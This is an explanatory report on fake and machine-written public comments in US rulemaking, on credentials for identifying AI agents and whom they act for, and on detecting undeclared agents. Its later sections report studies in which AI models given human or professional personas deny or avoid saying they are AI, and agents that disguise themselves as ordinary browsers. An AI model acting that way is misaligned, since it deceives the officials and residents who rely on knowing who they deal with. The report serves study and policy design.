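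The student made up names and addresses, whereas the industry used real ones, according to the report quoted by HuffPost. Fraud with invented names can be harder to notice because there is no real person who might complain about being impersonated, though it also wrongs fewer people.

Outsiders who studied only the text of the comments got part of the story wrong. Weiss, relying on earlier analyses, wrote in 2019 that about 17 million comments favoured repeal and 5 million opposed it. That cannot be right if 9.3 million fake comments alone opposed it. The attorney general's office could correct the account because it had obtained internal emails, bank records and invoices, which beSpacific's *Fake Comments* lists among the evidence. Similar wording can show that comments share a source, but investigators usually need business records to identify it.

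None of these comments required a modern AI model. Software produced some of them by swapping phrases in a template, and the marketing firms needed little more than lists of names.

### Machine-written comments in Idaho

Weiss wanted to know what would happen if automated comments didn't look formulaic. In October 2019, Idaho was seeking a federal waiver to attach work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A waiver is not a new rule, but the federal Medicaid agency invited public comments on the request in a similar way to rulemaking. Over about four days, Weiss's program submitted 1,001 comments written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments the agency received.

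Weiss then asked 108 people, recruited online, to judge whether individual comments came from a bot or a human. All had first passed a test with more obvious examples. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. Each comment was under 500 characters, which gave the judges little evidence, and agency staff who know Medicaid well might have done better.

Weiss ran the experiment with an older AI model, the smallest version of GPT-2, and read through about 2,000 of its drafts to choose the coherent ones. Current models would need far less human help. The program that submitted the comments only repeated a fixed routine, so it was not an AI agent.

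Weiss stopped once the machine-written comments were a majority, told the agency which ones they were and withdrew them, so they should not have affected the decision. But their content exposed a weakness in the principle that comments are not votes. Many made arguments like those courts had accepted when blocking similar waivers in other states, and an agency can assess such an argument without knowing who wrote it. Others described personal experience. One, supposedly from a social worker with more than 35 years' experience, described families without transport or telephones. If the social worker does not exist, that comment is false evidence, and even one such comment may mislead an agency that carefully reads every comment on its merits.

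### The Administrative Conference's distinctions

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, took up these problems in 2021. Its researchers, led by Steven Balla, separated three things that public debate often runs together. The Living Library's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* gives their definitions:

- In a mass comment campaign, an organisation arranges for large numbers of identical or nearly identical comments.
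- A computer-generated comment is one that software has written.
- A fraudulent or "malattributed" comment carries the name of someone who did not submit it.

A comment can fit one or more of these definitions. A trade union that asks its members to send the same letter is running a mass campaign, which involves no fraud and may not involve AI. A resident who asks a chatbot for a letter and sends it under their own name has submitted a computer-generated comment, but hasn't deceived anyone about who holds the opinion. The comment in Langsam's name would have been fraudulent even if someone had typed it by hand.

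The Conference's advice followed these distinctions. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* reports that the Conference urged agencies to welcome identical comments as a single comment with many signatures, and to consider different ways of displaying comments online. Combining identical comments would let an agency read the argument once and still see how many people supported it, though the count would only be as reliable as the signatures. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) adds that the recommendation covered tests meant to stop automated submissions and software that groups duplicates, and encouraged agencies to explain more openly which comments help them and how they treat the rest.

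Campaign groups feared that agencies would use the fraud to justify discounting ordinary people. In a joint statement published by Free Press, they welcomed the Conference's attempt to separate real comments from fake ones, but worried that a draft still portrayed mass comments as a disruption. Their concern is reasonable, because sending a form letter is one of the cheapest ways to take part in rulemaking, and people who cannot afford a lawyer may have few other ways to do so.

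### Southern California's gas heater rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set manufacturers targets for electric models, rising from 30% of sales in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and charged them a fee on each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. More than 20,000 emails opposed them, though most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules on 6 June by seven votes to five.

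The emails came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that sells campaign software and advertises itself as AI-powered. The Los Angeles Times investigated them using public records, and Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints its story. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, ran the campaign. Sempra is the parent of the gas utility SoCalGas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region to produce the messages.

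District staff became suspicious and wrote to some of the people named on the emails to ask whether they had sent or authorised the comments. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, staff contacted 172 people and five replied. Two confirmed their messages, and three knew nothing about them.

Three denials are enough to show that something went wrong, but not to show how many of the other 20,000 emails were sent without consent. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample, the true share of people who had not agreed could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were probably not a random sample, since someone who discovers a forged letter may be more likely to reply than someone who remembers sending one. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

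Staff also found an email thanking the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. The error suggests that nobody checked the text carefully, which could happen with or without AI. Staff also found that several messages presented as coming from different people shared a single CiviClick address. This is weak evidence of fraud, because a platform that sends letters for consenting supporters might well use its own address for all of them.

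### What is known about AI's part in the campaign

The Los Angeles Times reported that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since denied that it used any, but confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that the denial was hard to believe and made an investigation more important.

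Later accounts have often gone beyond the evidence. The Government Technology headline and Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) both call the comments AI-generated. ("Astroturf" means fake grassroots support.) Planning Magazine goes further, saying that AI agents are diluting communities' voices in Los Angeles. But the same article reports that the district examined language patterns and metadata and did not definitively conclude that AI had written the emails. Nothing published so far shows that an AI agent chose the recipients, wrote the messages or sent them on its own.

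The best-documented fault in the South Coast case is that people's names appeared on letters they say they knew nothing about. In *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, Mary Nichols, who chaired California's state air regulator for 17 years, calls the use of residents' identities without their knowledge the most concerning part of the affair.

### The Bay Area emails

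The evidence on consent is stronger in the San Francisco area, where the Common Sense Coalition used another platform, Speak4, to email board members of the Bay Area Air District. The emails called for studies of the economic effects of the district's rules. The coalition is a project of the Bay Area Council, a business association whose members include Chevron and other oil companies.

A watchdog that follows the utility and fossil fuel industries obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle's *'This was forged'* then reported that residents denied sending them. One resident, Anthony Clewis, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." At least 10 of the 85 were sent without the named person's consent, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026).

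At least 12% of the known emails were therefore unauthorised. Speak4 also advertises its use of AI, but as in the South Coast case, it is unclear what AI contributed. Because the emails went privately to board members, other residents could not read or rebut them until the watchdog requested the records.

Similarly, in North Carolina in 2025, CiviClick's software produced emails supporting a gas pipeline. Takemura describes how two county commissioners replied to people they believed were constituents and learned that those people had not sent the messages.

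### How officials have responded

In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast campaign. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney* describes a search tool, built from the district's records, that lets residents check whether someone submitted a comment in their name. In March, 22 state and local officials asked the attorney general and four district attorneys to examine both California campaigns. No formal investigation had begun by mid-March.

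The South Coast board sent its rules back to a committee after the vote, without a timetable for reconsidering them. Nastri told the board in March that staff were considering a more aggressive check of the emails and a secure portal for future comments. By June the district was also considering requiring human verification of every submission. Each of these measures could make it harder for honest residents to comment.

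The main legal response is California's SB 1159. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records that the Assembly passed it 74–0 and the Senate approved the final version 37–0. But Citizen Portal reports that at a committee hearing on the bill, Senator Niello asked who would be accountable if a consulting firm or a foreign actor flooded a local government. Cabaldon replied that the bill created no new enforcement duties.

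The law's ban on using AI to fake a person's participation could have covered the South Coast emails only if the campaign used AI, which is disputed. If Clevinger is right that it didn't, someone could repeat the campaign with the same unauthorised names after the law takes effect without breaching the ban. Other laws on fraud or identity theft might still apply.

### Whether the comments changed any decision

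No public evidence shows that fake comments changed the outcome in any of these cases. They are most likely to have done so in the South Coast vote, where the rules would have passed if two opponents had switched sides. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink, a consultant with an obvious interest in taking the credit, said in a sponsored magazine article that the platform had made "the ultimate difference". Evan George, who watched the meeting online, recalls in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* that many board members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes.

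But the board was under plenty of other pressure. Almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, by Klink's count. A federal prosecutor had warned that the Trump administration would challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many objected to the cost. A board member who mentioned worried constituents could have meant any of these people.

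Influence alone would not make the vote improper. If most of the 20,000 people had agreed to the emails sent in their names, the board was responding to real constituents organised by a lobbyist, which is an ordinary part of politics. To prove that fraud changed the result, an investigator would have to show that the emails swayed at least two members and that enough of the emails were unauthorised to matter. Useful evidence, none of which is public, would include members' stated positions before the emails arrived, their private messages about how to vote, and a much larger check of the people named.

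The planners of the net neutrality campaign instead wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, according to the documents James's office obtained. They evidently thought he already supported it. The commission voted three to two for repeal in December 2017. Fake comments may have made the decision easier to defend in public without changing anyone's vote, and that effect is even harder to measure.

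The influence of fake comments is sometimes easier to trace in a written rulemaking, because the agency has to explain its final rule. A reader can look for a change that rests on a fact found only in a fake comment. Nobody appears to have identified such a change in the net neutrality decision.

Fake comments also do harm even when they don't change the outcome. Plummer argues in Planning Magazine that they make all comments less credible, and that the safeguards agencies then add will discourage people from taking part. Officials who have learned to distrust comments from the public may also ignore genuine ones.

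### What a duty to disclose AI would have caught

A requirement to label every comment that an AI wrote or submitted would have had little bearing on most of the fraud in these cases.

| Campaign | AI's part | Did the named people agree? | What an honest AI label would have told officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband-funded comments, 2017 | None reported | No, in 8.5 million cases | Nothing |
| Student's comments, 2017 | Automated software, with no AI model reported | They did not exist | Nothing, unless the duty covered all bots |
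| Weiss's experiment, 2019 | Wrote every comment | They did not exist | That software had written the comments |
| South Coast emails, 2025 | Disputed | Three of five who replied had not | At most, that AI had helped with the wording |
| Bay Area emails, 2025 | Unclear | At least ten had not | At most, that AI had helped with the wording |

Weiss's experiment is the only one of these cases that a labelling requirement clearly fits. Officials reading 1,001 labelled comments would have known to ask where they came from and to treat the personal stories with caution. A law covering every automated account, like California's failed AB 410, might also have applied to the student, but mainly as another charge for prosecutors to bring.

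In the two California campaigns, an AI label would not have helped officials tell genuine comments from forged ones, even if AI had written every word. The same label would have appeared on emails from residents who had approved an AI-drafted letter and on emails sent in the names of residents who had never heard of it. Officials who discounted all labelled comments would have dismissed the genuine ones too.

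A label is more useful when a real person holds the opinion and has agreed to submit it, but has put in little effort. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that lets someone register an objection to housing projects and then automatically sends it to every project under review. A planning officer might want to know that the objector had probably never looked at the particular site, and an honest label could help with that.

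Unauthorised comments are sent without the consent of the people they name, so an agency can address them only by finding out whether each person agreed to the message. That requires something close to a mandate, with a record of who approved which text and when. If the South Coast emails had come with such records, the district could have checked all 20,000 without waiting for replies from 172 people.

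## How could an agent prove who runs it and for whom it acts?

A label is only a claim that an agent is an AI, but credentials could let a tax office check who runs the agent and for whom it acts. A digital signature on each web request can identify the operator, an access token can identify both the resident and the agent, and a signed mandate can set out what the resident has allowed. Companies already use parts of this technology, but no public office appears to accept all three from residents' own agents yet.

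Two research papers laid much of the groundwork. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could then look up details such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctioned. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending the protocols that websites already use for logins and permissions, so that an agent could prove its own identity, its user's identity and the limits its user had set.

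Later work has mostly reused existing protocols, as South and colleagues suggested. The signatures now in use identify an operator's web address rather than a single instance of an agent, and thousands of agents may share one address.

### Signatures on web requests

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is developing Web Bot Auth, a way for automated software to sign its web requests. An IETF working group adopted the main document, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), as its draft on 1 September. Meunier and Major work for Google and for Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites.

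The operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key at a web address it controls. The agent's software signs part of each request with the private key. It also sends the address of the public key and a line stating what the signature covers and when it expires. The office fetches the public key to check the signature. Any program can copy another's user-agent string, but it cannot produce the signature without the private key.

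A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The office can reasonably infer the operator if the address belongs to a company it knows. Otherwise, it learns only whether it has dealt with the same party before. An operator with a bad record can abandon one address and set up another, and the draft does not try to prevent this.

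The signature also does not prove that the sender is an AI. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, much as a program can use a person's password.

The draft is better suited to software that reads pages than to software that files forms. The signature only has to cover the name of the website and the address of the key, so anyone who intercepted it could reuse it with a different form on the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. To protect the text of an objection, which travels in the body of the request, the agent also has to sign a digest, a short code calculated from the text that no longer matches if anyone alters it. The draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A tax office should require it, since otherwise the signature would not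 show that the operator's agent sent this particular objection.

Sometimes the office can't complete the check, perhaps because the operator's key address is temporarily offline. Meunier and Major advise websites to record such requests as "unverified" rather than as valid or forged. If a resident files an objection on the last permitted day, how the office records the request could decide whether it accepts the objection.

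Stolen keys are a harder problem. An operator can remove a stolen key from its web address, but the draft includes no way to alert the offices that rely on that key. An office may keep accepting the key until it next refreshes its saved copy, which could be a day later with the settings in the draft's example.

The IETF working group's charter had set April 2026 as the target for submitting the specifications for approval, so the work is running late. Some companies have gone ahead anyway. Cloudflare already recognises signed agents, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents on the market, found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed each request.

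### Access tokens that name the resident and the agent

The tax office can't learn from an operator's signature whose valuation is in dispute or whether the resident asked for help. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting limited access to an account, can supply much of this information. People use it when they let a calendar app read their email without giving the app their password.

If the tax office supported OAuth for agents, the agent would send the resident to the office's login page. The resident would log in and see what access the agent had requested. If the resident approved, the login service would issue an access token, which is signed data that the agent attaches to its requests. The office would check who issued the token, when it expires and which actions it covers. The agent would never need the resident's password, and the resident could cancel the agent's access without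 changing that password.

The token should name the resident and the agent separately, and Otsuka and colleagues describe an "actor" field that does this. If a token names only the resident, the office's records will show the resident acting, just as they would if the agent had used the resident's browser session. Naming the agent also lets the office block a faulty one without locking the resident out. Many organisations do not yet treat even their own agents as having separate identities; Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 21.9% for the share that do.

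OAuth works well when a resident authorises one agent directly, but much less well when agents pass work to each other. The resident's general assistant might delegate to a specialist tax agent, which might ask another agent to measure the neighbours' extensions. Each hand-over should narrow the permission, so that the measuring agent cannot file anything. But Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a whole chain of hand-overs, so the office could not confirm that the resident's authority had properly reached the tax agent.

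The signing draft does not fill this gap. In one of its examples, an agent and a remote browser both sign the same request. The signatures show that the browser passed on the agent's request, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

Asking the resident again at important moments would help. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common login standard, has proposed a way for agents to act on a user's behalf in which the user receives approval requests through a separate channel. Otsuka and colleagues object that this cannot keep up with the number of actions autonomous agents take. That is a serious problem for a company whose agents act thousands of times an hour, but a much smaller one for a resident who contests a valuation once a year.

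Tokens also need protection from theft, because an ordinary one works for whoever holds it. OAuth has extensions that tie a token to a key, so that a thief would need both, but the office has to require these extensions. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, also argues that ordinary tokens give limited support for lasting delegation and for tracing decisions across organisations.

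Despite these weaknesses, OAuth is the most likely foundation for agents' permissions because so much software already uses it. Booth and colleagues note that OAuth is the main way to authorise agents under the Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

### A signed mandate

An access token usually expresses permission as a few labels that the service has chosen, such as "read valuations" or "file objections". A mandate can be more specific. For the property-tax case, it might allow an agent run by a named company to:

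- read the records for one address;
- file one objection to the 2026 valuation, once the resident has approved the text;
- answer the office's questions about that objection until 31 March 2027.

It might also forbid the agent to change bank details or accept a settlement.

The resident would sign the mandate with a key on an identity card or in a digital wallet, preferably one issued at a high assurance level. The office would check the signature and the expiry date, compare the requested action with the mandate's limits, and look up whether the resident had withdrawn permission. It would need to repeat that last check each time the agent acted, because the resident might dismiss the agent while the objection was pending. Withdrawing permission would stop the agent's next step but would not undo an objection it had already filed.

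The most developed examples come from payments. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global identifier for companies and other legal entities, proposes "Agent Mandate Credentials", which would let an agent prove its identity, its delegated authority and its links to an organisation. GLEIF has an obvious interest in a design built around its own identifier. The identifier could suit a claims firm that files for many clients, but private residents don't have one.

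Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show how a signed instruction, a restricted means of payment and a proper record might fit together, but does not know whether the approach will work for benefits, health, housing or complaints. That doubt is reasonable, because a computer can easily tell whether a payment exceeds £50, but not whether an objection makes the argument the resident wanted. South and colleagues proposed turning instructions in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce, but such instructions leave a lot out. If a resident says only "get my tax down", somebody still has to decide whether the agent may take the case to a tribunal.

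### One objection, check by check

Suppose the agent runs in its operator's cloud and files the objection through a tax office system that supports all these credentials. The office could make the following checks before accepting the filing.

| What the office checks | What a pass establishes | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's signature, including a digest of the objection | A holder of the operator's key signed this text | Whether an AI or a simple script sent it, and whether the resident agreed |
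| The access token | Someone logged in to the resident's account and approved this agent | Whether that person was the resident |
| The mandate's signature, limits, expiry and withdrawal status | Someone with the resident's signing key allowed this type of filing, and the permission still stands | Whether the resident has seen this objection |
| The office's own limits, such as one objection per home | The filing is within what the office accepts from agents | Whether the objection is accurate |
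| A fresh confirmation from the resident | Someone with the resident's phone approved the final text | Whether they read it properly |

The office also has to check that the credentials belong together. If it verified each one separately, one company's agent could present a genuine mandate that the resident had given to another company.

If any check fails, Loosemore would have the office refuse the request and give a reason. If they all pass, the office would carry it out and send the resident a receipt, so the resident can see and challenge what the agent did.

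The fresh confirmation is the best evidence that the resident approved the actual text, as long as the agent cannot complete it for them. An emailed link proves little if the agent can read the resident's mailbox. A wallet app that shows the objection and requires a fingerprint is much better. It would also create the record of consent that the South Coast district lacked.

These checks can limit some of the damage if someone hijacks the agent. The agent would still have valid credentials, but the office would reject an attempt to redirect a tax refund because the mandate does not allow it. The office could not reject a foolish objection to the valuation on those grounds. The Dutch objection about the vanished mill could have passed every check in the table, unless the resident had noticed the mistake at the end.

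Most of these credentials also need a web or machine connection. A resident could attach a signed mandate to an email, but a clerk on the telephone has no comparable way to check one.

### Estonia's AI ID codes

Estonia has gone further than most countries towards giving residents' agents an official identity. On 17 June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's proposal for "AI ID codes". According to the Estonian government's announcement, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the codes are meant to let people give an agent limited powers instead of all of their own. One agent might only view data, while another could prepare a document or draw up a payment within a financial limit. The announcement gave no start date.

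Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, disputes some headlines that suggested AI agents would gain legal rights. His *Built for Delegation* (2026) is the most detailed public account of the design, though he describes it as personal reflections and not government policy.

Ilves explains the plan as an extension of how Estonians already act for each other. Every resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which government registers and banks all use to identify that person. The code is not secret, and knowing it does not let anyone log in. An accountant who files a company's taxes uses their own login, and the tax board's system records what the company has allowed them to do. Ilves found at least 191 permissions that a person can grant for tax and customs reporting alone.

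In the design Ilves describes, a person could request a second code for software to use. It would have the same format as a personal code but probably begin with 9, so that officials and computer systems could tell the two apart. A separate register would link the code to its owner. The owner could use it with dozens of agents and replace them at will, and the mandates would stay attached to the code.

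A tax office that received such a code, with proof that the agent was entitled to use it, would know that it was dealing with software, whom the software acted for and within what limits. It would not necessarily know which company ran the agent, or which of the owner's agents had made a mistake. It would still need the operator's signature to establish those facts.

The government has since narrowed the plan, which initially included companies and allowed several agents per person. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported on 26 October that only individuals would be able to register at first, with one agent each. The one-agent limit may mean one code per person, which would be close to what Ilves describes. If it means one particular piece of software, residents will have to update the register whenever they switch agents. Excluding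 companies would also leave out claims firms, which filed many of the Dutch tax objections.

Critics of the proposal warn that it could create security risks and fail to meet its goals. A shared register of this kind could presumably attract criminals if an entry helped them act in someone's name. That risk depends on what an agent must present besides the code.

On 12 November, the cabinet approved a bill that would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an "agent code", according to *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). Parliament must approve the bill before it can take effect.

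Offices also have to learn how to use the codes. Estonia's state information authority (RIA) is working on this in a separate project, *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, which has a budget of €1 million and runs from May 2026 to April 2028. The project will define how an office can establish whom an agent represents and what the agent may do, then test these checks on one complete service process.

RIA wants offices to distinguish between retrieving information, taking an action, and obtaining a person's approval or signature. An agent allowed to read a valuation would not automatically be allowed to contest it, and one allowed to contest it might still need the resident's signature. The test covers only one service, so Estonians could have agent codes well before most offices are ready to check them.

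### NIST's agent-identity project

NIST has begun with a narrower problem. In its February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how organisations could tell agents from people, link each agent to a user, limit its access and keep reliable records of its actions. They also asked how an agent could prove its authority to take a specific action, which is the proof a tax office would need.

However, the first project covers only agents inside enterprises, where the organisation can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. The suggested uses include managing staff calendars, responding to security problems and helping to write code. Booth and colleagues excluded "external agents from untrusted sources" from this project but said later stages could cover public-facing agents and those of individuals.

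The first project therefore does not cover residents' agents. A tax office might still use the results to manage AI agents that help its own staff, and some of the technical work should also apply to residents' agents, since OAuth is among the standards under consideration.

NIST is now planning a demonstration at its cybersecurity centre, and Galluzzo was due to explain at a conference on 10 November how the responses to the paper had shaped it. NIST intends the demonstration to produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. Organisations could copy these systems, but the guide would not oblige anyone to accept agents.

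### Gatekeepers

Credentials could let a few large companies decide which agents may use public services. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that when websites treat agents differently from other visitors, they mostly refuse them, and that a few intermediaries enforce these refusals for many sites. If a tax office relied on one of these intermediaries, it might turn away a small developer's agent without any official having considered whether it should, and the taxpayer could not choose another tax office.

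The same study nevertheless favours signed requests, because they would let any operator prove its identity without owning a range of internet addresses. Websites often recognise automated visitors by such addresses, which Meunier and Major describe as expensive to buy and difficult to manage. Anyone with a web address can publish a key. The signing draft does not require prior dealings between the operator and the website, and the IETF group's charter commits the group to avoiding "architectural bottlenecks".

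This makes it easier to prove an identity, but someone still has to decide which identities are acceptable. An office could keep that decision for itself by publishing its criteria and giving unfamiliar operators tighter limits instead of refusing them. A public registry, like the one in Senator Warner's bill, would at least make whoever decides answerable under public law. RIA cites the risk of depending on foreign proprietary systems as a reason for Estonia to develop its own arrangements.

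### Tracing what residents do

A credential that names the resident could also help officials connect dealings that are now separate. A question about debt relief, a complaint about a councillor and a tax objection might all carry the same code. Estonians are used to one number that works across government, but people in countries without such a number may find this much more intrusive.

The privacy risk comes mostly from tokens and mandates, since request signatures normally identify an operator. But Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person could be used to track that person, and they recommend avoiding long-lived identifiers where possible.

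*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents send a token that links them to a user's existing credentials without revealing who the user is. An office could then answer a general enquiry knowing that an account holder was behind it, but not which one. The organisation that issued the token might still be able to identify the user, who would have to trust that organisation or the laws that bind it.

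For enquiries and comments that an office would accept anonymously from a human, it should not require an agent to present a named credential.

### Liability

Suppose an agent with valid credentials withdraws a resident's objection by mistake, and the resident misses the deadline to file another. The credentials would help show who ran the agent and what the resident had allowed, but they would not determine who should bear the loss.

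Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can show that an agent was technically authorised, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose a system of their own design that would register each AI agent and tie it to an identified legal person and to legal terms that computers can check. Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents.

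Even without a special framework, courts can draw on the rules they have long used in disputes about human representatives who exceeded their authority. A mandate would give them better evidence than a chat history. If the mandate did not allow the agent to withdraw objections, the resident could argue that the office should have refused the request. If it did, the office could better defend accepting the request, and the resident might have to pursue the operator instead. The outcome would still be uncertain, because a software agent is not legally the same as a human representative. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by stating when an agent's filing binds the person it names.

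### Agents that carry no credentials

The most serious objection is that only willing agents take part. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six sent web requests that resembled those of a person using Chrome. Some of these products may have changed since the survey, but *FP-Agent* (2026) also found that some browsing agents do not identify themselves, and concluded that this makes voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth ineffective.

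"Ineffective" is fair if the aim is to find every agent, but it is too harsh for the signing draft, which was written to help websites serve cooperative agents safely. Meunier and Major themselves say that a website learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature, since the request may come from a person or from software that isn't meant to evade anything.

Offices can encourage operators to cooperate by offering benefits to agents with credentials. These might include a direct connection, automatic progress updates or permission to handle several related filings together. Residents would then have a reason to choose operators that support the system, and operators that want customers would have a commercial reason to support it.

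An office can also refuse unsigned requests on a connection reserved for machines. It cannot do the same on its ordinary website without turning away residents who fill in forms themselves, because their browsers don't sign requests. As long as that website is open to people, an agent can use it without presenting credentials of its own.

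## Can an institution tell when an agent does not declare itself?

Staff who suspect an undeclared agent can ask the sender, trust their own judgement, run the text through a detector or look at how the visitor uses the site. Researchers have tested each approach, but mostly on chatbots, essays and recorded voices. No published study appears to have tested whether officials can recognise the agents that residents send them.

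### Asking whether it is an AI

EU law expects providers to design agents that answer truthfully when asked whether they are AI, but AI models do so less reliably than the law assumes. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) put 20 written versions of the question to six models. They combined each version with 35 sets of background instructions and ran every combination ten times, which gave 7,000 answers per model. Most of the team works at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models.

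They sorted the answers into three groups. In an explicit disclosure, the model clearly identifies itself as an AI. An ambiguous answer avoids the question; when asked whether it was human, one model replied that the question was "kinda deep for me". In a non-disclosure, the model claims to be human or denies being an AI. Only explicit disclosures counted as successes.

When the instructions described a helpful assistant, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. A simple human persona, such as a name, a sex and an age, cut the rate to under 50% for most of them. When told to hide that it was an AI, every text model disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of its answers. Gausen and colleagues then added a rule that the model must always disclose when asked, but disclosure stayed below 25% when the two instructions conflicted.

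An operator might give an agent a persona without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by telling it to write as an experienced tax adviser. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested 16 openly available models in professional roles by asking how they had acquired their expertise, which invited disclosure without demanding it. The models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers when they had no professional role, but in only 36.2% when they had one. The rate was 60.1% for a financial adviser and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon role, an instruction to answer honestly about its true nature raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to be honest barely helped. Providers that want to improve disclosure can therefore do a good deal.

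People also ask the question in many ways. *RealityTest* (2026), also from the AI Security Institute, collected written and spoken responses from 784 people in 49 countries on what they would say to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. Only 31% of the responses asked directly. Others asked about the speaker's life or set a task, and 37% did not explicitly try to find out.

The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The text models disclosed between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. Among the text models, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed 92% of the time, GPT-5.1 86% and the older GPT-4o 13%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the model. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

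A clerk can be fairly sure that a caller who says "yes, I'm an AI" is telling the truth, since few people would pretend to be software. A denial is much less informative. Suppose the clerk thinks a caller is equally likely to be a person or an AI. If AI callers admit it half the time, a caller who does not admit it still has a one-in-three chance of being an AI. If they admit it only 3% of the time, the chance is 49%, barely below the 50% the clerk started with. By email, a resident may also answer the question personally after an agent has written everything else.

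### Human judgement of text

People do badly at recognising AI in short written conversations. In the Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. After five minutes, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without those instructions.

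Judges still could not reliably tell the AI from a human when they had more time. In a replication with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, they chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*).

Those judges knew that one of the two was an AI and had a real person to compare it with. A clerk who opens an email has neither advantage. The judges mostly made small talk, though, whereas a clerk can ask about a property and check the answer against the file. This may expose an invented resident, but an agent with access to a real resident's papers could also answer correctly.

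Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish to be harder for an AI, because models are trained on much less of it and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They ran a Turing test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and 36 judges. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

The judges did worst when they relied on wording or grammar, and were wrong more often than right in those 58 rounds. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They did somewhat better when they looked for memories and feelings, or for known weaknesses of AI models. This ranking is tentative because there were only 36 judges, but it is a reason to distrust a clerk's feeling that a letter is too formal or too fluent to be human.

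Some people are very good at recognising AI-written text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study in which five people who used AI models every day made one mistake across 300 English non-fiction articles. It also cites a Japanese web survey whose participants recognised human text as human only 31.5% of the time. Regular use of AI may explain part of the difference, and an article gives a reader much more evidence than a short objection does. The volunteers in Weiss's Medicaid experiment saw only short comments and did no better than chance.

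### Human judgement of voices

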